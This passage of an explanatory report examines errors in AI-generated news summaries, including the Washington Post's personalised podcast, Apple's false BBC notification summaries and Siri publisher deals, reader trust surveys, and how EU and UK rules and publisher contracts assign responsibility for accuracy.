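| A separate version for each of 100,000 readers | 100,000 | 4,000 | 9,500 | 13,500 | 1,000 |

At three minutes a review, one editor could check the 27 flagged summaries in under an hour and a half. The newspaper could also review all 200 in ten hours without relying on the checker. The 13,500 reviews, however, would take 675 hours, or about 84 editors working eight-hour shifts. About 70% of what they read would be fine, so they would also get used to approving it.

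Improving the checker has limited benefit. To miss only two errors among 100,000 outputs, it would have to catch 99.96% of the bad ones, and a more sensitive checker usually flags more good outputs too.

The publisher could avoid the reviews by automatically replacing every flagged output with the shared, edited summary. That is a sensible fallback, but the 1,000 errors the checker didn't flag would still reach readers.

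Personalisation doesn't necessarily expose more people to errors. If 500 people read each of the 200 shared summaries, the two missed errors also reach 1,000 readers. But any of the 500 people who see the same mistake can report it, and one correction fixes it for everyone who reads the summary later. A personalised error has a single reader, who can't compare it with anyone else's version, so the newsroom may never hear of it.

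A compromise is to personalise the selection but not the wording. The newspaper could prepare each story in three lengths and two reading levels, which gives the six versions in the table. One editor would need about eight hours for the 162 reviews, and software could then choose the version and order for each reader. This rules out answering follow-up questions, but it would work for a daily briefing.

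### The Washington Post's personal podcast

The Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast" in its mobile app on 10 December 2025. According to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*, the software picks about four stories based on the user's reading and listening history and the topics they follow. Two AI voices discuss each story for less than two minutes. Users can also choose the topics, the hosts and a length of four to eight minutes. The Post developed the podcast in about six months with Eleven Labs, which makes AI voices.

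The Post had tested the scripts in three rounds, and in each round testers judged between 68% and 84% of them unfit to publish, according to *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025). The company's internal review concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much without adding risk. The product review team nevertheless recommended releasing the podcast. It proposed working with the newsroom on the remaining problems and labeling the podcast as unfinished and liable to make mistakes.

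Tani (2025) reports in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that journalists found errors in the podcasts almost at once. Some were mispronunciations, but the podcasts also invented quotes, misattributed real ones, and presented a source's opinion as the Post's position. An exact-match check on the scripts would have caught the invented quotes if the scripts marked direct speech. Listeners would have had more difficulty spotting them, because speech has no quotation marks and they don't have the article in front of them.

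By the morning after the launch, dozens of staff were complaining in the newsroom's internal standards channel. One asked what guardrails ensured accuracy, according to *The Post's A.I. 'Disaster'* (Darcy, 2025). Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, called the errors "frustrating for all of us". Another editor said the paper was warping its own journalism and should withdraw the tool immediately. The timing made matters worse because the White House had just launched a website attacking journalists, including some at the Post, for stories that carried corrections.

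The product team saw the errors as a normal part of testing. A spokesperson said that digital products go through a beta stage and launch fully only if they succeed with customers. In *Inside The Washington Post's product strategy*, Khosla had told Morrissey that technology people experiment and can live with getting something slightly wrong, while media people aim for perfection because they grew up with print, where a mistake is permanent. Khosla also argues that readers no longer want one version of the news. "One article for 100 million people doesn’t work anymore," Khosla said in *How The Washington Post is reinventing media for an AI-first, audience-driven future* (2026), published by Arc XP, the Post's software business. A product manager at a rival organisation told Tani that users often ask for personalisation. Craig Robertson of the Reuters Institute disagreed, saying that people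 worry about missing important stories.

The defence has some merit, because the company had told testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, to get the fullest possible list of problems. The failure rate is therefore not an error rate. But even if half of the failures were only precautionary, 34% to 42% of the scripts would still have been unfit to publish. The podcast also barely resembled a limited trial. Any registered user could play it, it appeared in the top section of the app, and the Post planned to promote it with notifications. A beta label can alert listeners to possible errors, but it doesn't help them identify which quotes are wrong.

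The team had built an algorithm to score the podcast on factual accuracy, attribution, the tone of the voices and how engaging it was. If such a score adds these qualities together, a lively script can offset a missing attribution. The Post planned to judge the podcast's success by how often people returned and how much they engaged, and neither measure would reveal a false quote that listeners believed.

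The Post kept the podcast running after the test results came out, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*. In May 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* still described the Post as experimenting with personalised AI podcasts. Museum of Failure's *Washington Post AI podcasts* says that cuts under the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, eventually ended all of the newspaper's podcasts, human and AI. It gives no date, and the claim needs better evidence. None of these accounts mentions a later round of tests that the scripts passed.

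### Summaries that an editor reads first

The Daily Beast, an American news site, tried a more cautious approach with its "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories. Its *Code of Standards on Artificial Intelligence* requires journalists to train before using AI, be involved at every step, check the facts rigorously before publication and tell readers about the AI. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error still got through. A 150-word summary contains perhaps ten or more checkable claims, and an editor who is supposed to save time by using AI has a reason not to look up each one.

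The Wall Street Journal's article summaries appear to have worked better. The Journal publishes AI-assisted summaries of its reporters' stories, and its policy requires a journalist to review any work with AI input before publication. Tobitt's list of about 30 AI incidents, last updated in September 2026, includes a dispute over a column in the Journal but nothing about its summaries. Their absence from the list is a good sign, but it doesn't show how often the summaries contain errors, because small mistakes seldom make the news.

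Business Insider also has human editors oversee its AI-written stories. By December 2025 it had published fewer than a dozen, and one needed a minor correction, according to Tani. That is too few to judge by, since one error in 11 stories is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 41%. At both Business Insider and the Journal, all readers get the same text, so an editor can read it first.

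### What pass mark is defensible, and who should set it?

The pass mark should be stricter for more serious errors. A single invented quote or false accusation against a named person in testing should stop the tool's release. For minor faults, the publisher can compare the tool with its own staff. Editors would mark human and AI summaries of the same articles without knowing which is which, and the tool would have to do at least as well as the staff. This also answers the complaint that newsrooms demand perfection, since human journalists make mistakes too.

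The acceptable rate of serious errors should depend on how many summaries a publisher produces. A newspaper that publishes 200 a day and will accept one serious error a month needs a rate of about one in 6,000. To establish that with 95% confidence, editors would have to check about 18,000 summaries, or three months' output, and find no serious errors. Few newspapers will do that before a launch. Until they have the evidence, they should keep reviewing every summary, which is possible at 200 a day but not at 100,000.

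Publishers can't rely on AI companies' benchmarks to decide whether a model is good enough, because those benchmarks rarely measure what matters in a newsroom, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* points out. Comparing two chatbots side by side is no substitute. Florent Daudens of the AI company Hugging Face says in Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* that such comparisons show which style people prefer, not which summary is more accurate.

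The head of standards should set the limits for accuracy and attribution and be able to block a release that fails them, because the product carries the newsroom's name and its journalists have to answer for the errors. MediaPost reports that one of Politico's AI tools, Report Builder, generated false statements, and that Joe Schatz, a deputy editor-in-chief, argued that the tool need not meet Politico's usual editorial standard because it sits "outside the newsroom". But a customer who reads a false statement under Politico's name has no reason to know which department runs the tool.

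Editors and developers should agree on the pass mark before the test, so that developers can't explain away a failure and editors can't raise the mark afterwards. Otherwise, product teams may object that a newsroom with a veto would never approve anything. A tool that fails could still go to staff or to a small group of volunteers who agree to report errors.

Editors should check live output that the automatic checker passed as well as what it flagged. In the hypothetical example with 100,000 personalised versions, a random sample of 300 unflagged outputs would contain three or four errors on average. If editors start finding ten, perhaps after the supplier updates the model, the publisher can switch back to the shared summaries until it finds the cause.

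## Who is responsible when a platform summarises a publisher's journalism?

A publisher controls the summaries it makes of its own articles. When a platform summarises those articles, the platform's developer chooses the sources, writes the rules and decides whether to fix a mistake, and the publisher's AI policy does not apply. Readers still see the publisher's name or logo beside the summary.

It seems fair to hold the publisher and the platform each responsible for what they control, but either can cause an error. Suppose a local paper reports that closing the library will save £180,000 a year when the finance officer had said £108,000. A platform that repeats the figure has summarised the article faithfully, and the paper made the mistake. If the paper corrects its article and the platform keeps showing the old figure, the platform is at fault from that point. If the article was right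 and the model swapped two digits, the paper has done nothing wrong. A reader who sees only the summary can't tell which of these happened.

### Apple's false news alerts

In late 2024, Apple's newest iPhones began using AI to summarise notifications, including alerts from news apps. The summaries looked as if they came from the news organisations. Some users received a false summary with the BBC's logo saying that Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Other false summaries said that Luke Littler had won a darts final that hadn't yet been played and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025).

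The BBC complained in December. Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make clearer that AI had written the summaries, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Press groups said this was not enough, and the software then got a Washington Post story wrong. In mid-January, Apple switched the summaries off for all news and entertainment apps but kept them, in italics, for other apps. Silicon Republic reported that the feature would return with a beta warning and a way to turn it off for individual apps from the lock screen. News summaries returned later in 2025 with iOS 26, as an option with a warning that they may change a headline's meaning.

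Italics and warnings help people recognise an AI summary, but they don't make it more accurate, and someone glancing at a phone is unlikely to verify it. These labels also gave the BBC no more control over the summaries. It could correct its own article in minutes, but it had to wait weeks for an answer about a false headline under its logo.

Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, said Apple should not bring the feature back until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. No test can show that the risk is zero, and newsrooms don't meet that standard either. Apple could reasonably have offered a measured error rate and a contact who could withdraw a false alert the same day.

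### Fourteen publishers under one summary

Google Discover is a feed of stories that Google picks for smartphone users. Tobitt (June 2026) reported in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* that Google had started to replace some publishers' links in the feed with AI-written posts. Each post shows about two sentences, followed by small logos of the outlets it cites. Nicola Agius, who leads search and Discover at the British publisher Reach, found one that grouped 14 publishers' stories about Jennifer Lopez appearing at an Ariana Grande concert. Agius could open only People magazine's story, although the outlets had taken several angles.

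Fourteen logos under a two-sentence summary show which outlets covered an event but not which one reported each detail. If one outlet got something wrong, the other 13 appear to confirm it. This matters little for a pop concert, but if the story were the library vote, the single link might go to a national site that had rewritten the council's press release, while the local paper that interviewed the librarian got only a logo. Google was using the feature sporadically at the time, and what one editor saw on screen isn't enough to tell how often a group has just one working link.

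### What Apple agreed with publishers

On 30 November 2026, Apple announced that it would pay publishers whose reporting its assistant, Siri AI, uses in answers. The first group includes the BBC and the Washington Post, whose headlines Apple's software had garbled two years earlier. It also includes the Associated Press, the Guardian, CNN, Newsmax and some American local papers, according to *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers* (Scire, 2026).

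Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* notes that the companies did not disclose the financial terms. The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool to Improve its Siri AI* cites two people familiar with the deals, who said that Apple has set aside a pool of money and will divide it according to how much it uses each publisher's content. Under such a formula, a publisher earns the same from an answer that misquotes its article as from one that quotes it correctly. If the pool is fixed, a publisher also earns more only when its share of the content Siri uses grows.

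Apple said that answers include links to their sources. It also said that the partnerships would make answers "more timely and accurate", but Scire doesn't mention a promised error rate, a deadline for corrections or a right for publishers to have wrong answers removed. The contracts may include such terms, but readers can't see them and so can't hold Apple to them.

Scire tried Siri AI on the day of the announcement. It summarised the news reasonably well but linked to it badly. For news about Boston, it linked to the home pages of the Boston Globe and two local broadcasters, none of them on Apple's list. Readers can't check a claim from a link to a home page. For the day's top news, it named five stories but gave only two links, one to a roundup on a site called DailyAI. It gave no source for the three weekend stories it ranked highest. A few questions on launch day are a small test, and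 Apple may not have added the partners' articles yet, but the promise of links was already public.

The publisher has a contract with Apple, but Siri AI runs on Google's Gemini models, so an error in one of its answers may come from a model that Google trained.

### Whom readers blame

When an AI summary of a news story contains errors, some readers blame the publisher as well as the company that made the summary. In BBC research cited by the EBU, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if this happened. Just over a third, and almost half of under-35s, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

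Ponsford (2025) reports in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* that 36% of the 2,000 people in the BBC's survey thought AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate. Another 31% wanted the government or regulators to set and enforce rules, and 23% said news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name, even when AI caused the error. Yet 35% instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news.

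The wording may explain the gap between 23% and 35%. People often agree with a statement they wouldn't have picked from several options. "AI-generated news" could also include stories a publisher produces with its own tools, for which it is responsible. The 42% is a prediction people made about themselves, not a measured loss of trust.

A later survey also links trust in an AI answer to trust in the source it cites. Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in the UK for AOP, a trade body for online publishers. Reeves (2026) reports in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* that trust in an AI answer was above 90% among people who completely trusted the cited source, around 25% among those who neither trusted nor distrusted it, and around 10% among those who completely distrusted it. Reeves concludes that a trusted publisher's name makes the whole answer more believable,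 but some of the correlation could arise because trusting people tend to trust both the source and the answer. An experiment that showed everyone the same answer with different logos would separate the two explanations.

If Reeves is right, platforms benefit from a publisher's reputation when an answer is correct, and the publisher shares the damage when the answer is wrong. Few readers would discover that the original article was accurate, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

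In a separate British survey, Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, 63% looked to the government and independent regulators to govern AI, but people still held media brands directly responsible. A publisher can therefore expect complaints about summaries it didn't write and can't change.

### What publishers ask for

In May 2025, the EBU and WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, proposed five principles as the basis of a joint code of practice with technology companies. Broadcasting and magazine associations from several continents endorsed them. The EBU's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025) sets them out:

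1. AI developers should use news content only with the originator's authorisation.
2. They should fairly recognise the value of up-to-date, high-quality news.
3. The original source behind AI-generated material should be apparent and accessible to the public.
4. AI tools should draw on a plurality of news media.
5. Technology companies should enter a formal dialogue with news organisations to develop standards of safety, accuracy and transparency.

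These principles protect publishers' income as well as the public, and they can conflict. When the BBC blocks AI companies from copying its site, those companies' assistants have to answer from other outlets, so enforcing the first principle can make answers less accurate. Paying for content may also reduce plurality if a developer favours the outlets it has contracts with, as an OpenAI model appeared to do in the audit by Minici and colleagues. A small paper without a contract could lose visibility to a large paper that has one.

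The EBU and the BBC later described what a good answer looks like in their *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). It is in effect an editorial standard for other companies' systems, with four components. The right-hand column applies them to the library vote:

| Component | What a good answer does | In an answer about the library |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Gets facts, dates and relationships right, and quotes the exact words of the source | Gives the vote as seven to five and quotes "has had its day" word for word |
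| Context | Supplies the information and points of view a reader needs, with the right degree of certainty | Includes the librarian's case as well as the council's, and calls the saving an estimate |
| Opinion and fact | Separates the two, attributes opinions and adds no judgement that could damage a source's impartiality | Names Councillor Dale as the person who thinks the branch has had its day |
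| Sourcing | Backs its key claims with suitable sources that readers can open and check | Links to the report on the vote, not to the paper's home page |

The toolkit also lists 38 ways answers fail, 14 of which involve sourcing. An ordinary fact-check would miss some of these failures. For example, Perplexity found nothing about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk on the website of GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, and answered that, according to GPB, Musk had not made one, although GPB had taken no position.

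Refusing to answer a legitimate news question also counts as a failure, so a developer can't meet the standard just by declining every difficult question. An overconfident tone is a failure as well. The list is detailed enough to build tests from, but companies don't have to adopt it, and the broadcasters can only try to persuade them to.

The EBU also wants developers to regularly publish their error rates by language and market, and to link prominently to original articles in an agreed format. When its study of AI assistants came out in October 2025, it still preferred industry-led solutions. Vincent Peyregne, WAN-IFRA's chief executive, described the associated campaign as "an invitation to collaborate", not an attempt to blame anyone, according to FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT*. But Barbara Massing, director general of Deutsche Welle, one of the broadcasters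 in the EBU study, called for political regulation and a fair share of the returns. By July 2026, Advanced Television reported, the EBU was calling for concrete and enforceable accountability.

### What platforms have offered

Platforms have offered warnings, links and money. Apple's agreements go some way towards the first three principles, since publishers have consented, get paid and should receive links. Google defended its search summaries against NPR's test by arguing that the kind of questions NPR asked are rare. The BBC notes that AI chatbots all carry disclaimers telling users to double-check what they read. A disclaimer is honest, but it leaves thousands of readers to do a check that one editor could have done. It also conflicts with how platforms present summaries, because placing one at the top of a page makes it look like the most reliable thing there. None of these steps gives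 publishers and platforms the shared standard of accuracy that the fifth principle proposes.

### The AI Act's labelling rule

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when they use AI to generate or alter text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

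In guidelines from July 2026, the European Commission (2026) defines these terms. Text is "published" if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they have to pay. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health and any development that may be a relevant subject of public debate. In one of the Commission's examples, which closely resembles the library story, a newspaper's website carries an AI summary of a journalist's article about a town council's decision. The summary needs a label unless it qualifies for the exception.

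The exception has two conditions. First, either someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text, including its facts, or a responsible editor must exercise real control over it, with the power to change or reject it. Second, a person or company must hold ultimate legal responsibility for publication, and should make its contact details easy to find. A spell-check, an automated review, a quick approval or merely having an editorial policy isn't enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies.

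The table applies the rule to the kinds of summary described so far. The Commission addresses the first four directly, while the last three are inferences from its definitions:

| Text about the library vote | Label needed under Article 50(4)? |
|---|---|
| The paper's AI summary, fact-checked by an editor | No |
| The paper's AI summary, checked only by software | Yes |
| An approved summary whose substance AI then changes | Yes |
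| A chatbot's summary that only the person who asked can see | No |
| An AI summary that a platform shows to many users | Probably, unless the platform reviews it and accepts editorial responsibility |
| An AI summary of an alert on one person's phone | Probably not |
| A version that the paper's software writes for one reader | Unclear, because only one person sees it but that person didn't ask for it |

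A newspaper that publishes 200 AI summaries a day and reviews only the 27 that its checker flags would have to label the other 173. The label has to be noticeable from the start of the text, and a line in the terms of use is not enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. National authorities enforce most of these duties, and the EU's AI Office handles the systems under its supervision, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

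A voluntary code of practice from June 2026 lets news organisations qualify for the exception mostly through their existing editorial reviews and professional standards (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) therefore treats the rule as a question about how journalism is run rather than about technology.

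The labelling rule in Article 50(4) does little about the problems in this section, because a label shows how a text was made, not whether it is right. The rule doesn't require a platform to link to the article, correct an error or answer a publisher's complaint. It is also less likely to apply the more personalised a text is, although errors in personalised versions are the hardest to notice. Chatbot providers have a separate duty to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, but that duty doesn't cover the quality of the news.

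### Rules on recommenders and media freedom

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that use recommenders to explain in their terms and conditions which factors matter most in choosing what to show, and why, and to describe any options for changing them. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Users of these services can therefore choose a feed that doesn't depend on their past clicks.

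These duties apply to services that distribute other people's content, so they generally don't cover a newspaper that recommends its own articles. They also concern how items are selected, not how summaries are worded. A platform could fully explain why it showed a post about the library vote even if the post gave the wrong result.

The largest services must also assess and reduce risks to society, including risks to media pluralism. This duty could in principle cover misleading news summaries, but the law leaves the services considerable freedom in how they meet it. One measure it suggests is prominently marking false material that looks authentic, but this covers images, audio and video, not text. The EBU and the broadcasters that belong to it want regulators, both national and European, to apply the laws that already cover digital services and media pluralism, according to the EBU's *Largest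 study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025).

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, protects news organisations from arbitrary moderation. Before a very large platform removes a recognised news organisation's content, or makes it less visible, for breaking the platform's terms, it normally has to give its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply. To qualify, the news organisation must declare, among other things, that it doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. The platform makes no such promise about its own summaries of that organisation's work. The protection doesn't apply to search engines, or when a platform misrepresents an article rather than suppressing it.

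The Act defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection and organisation of content, whether or not national law makes anyone liable. A publisher has no such control over an AI answer on somebody else's service. The platform is much closer to having it, though the definition alone doesn't make the platform liable for errors.

### The UK's approach to Google

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has treated the problem as one of market power. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the authority impose specific rules on the company. The designation covers Discover and the AI answers in Google's search results but not the separate Gemini assistant. In January 2026, the authority proposed that Google should let publishers keep their content out of AI answers and take practical steps to attribute the content it uses.

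A real choice over AI summaries would strengthen publishers' position, because a publisher that relies on Google for readers has little power to object to a summary if objecting means disappearing from Google. But opting out protects a publisher's articles more than its readers. If the local paper withdraws, Google can still answer a question about the library from the council's press release. The proposals also don't set a standard of accuracy, and they don't apply to Apple, OpenAI or other companies that summarise news.

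### What a contract could add

None of these laws gives a publisher a clear right to have a false summary of its work corrected, so for now a contract is the most direct way to get that right. The contract could require the platform to put a link to the specific article beside each claim, run regular tests based on the toolkit, and remove a serious error within hours of a complaint. It could also let the publisher withdraw its name and logo if the error rate passes an agreed limit, without losing payment for work the platform has already used.

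Platforms can't predict every answer, but they can commit to testing a sample and responding quickly. A promise to remove errors works only if partner publishers hear of them, so the platform would have to give them a sample of the answers based on their journalism, with users' personal details removed.

Large publishers may be able to negotiate such terms, but a paper with three reporters probably can't. Small publishers could bargain together where competition law allows it, or a regulator could set minimum terms for everyone. Otherwise, the protection would go mainly to national and international outlets, even though local papers are the least able to monitor how platforms summarise their work.
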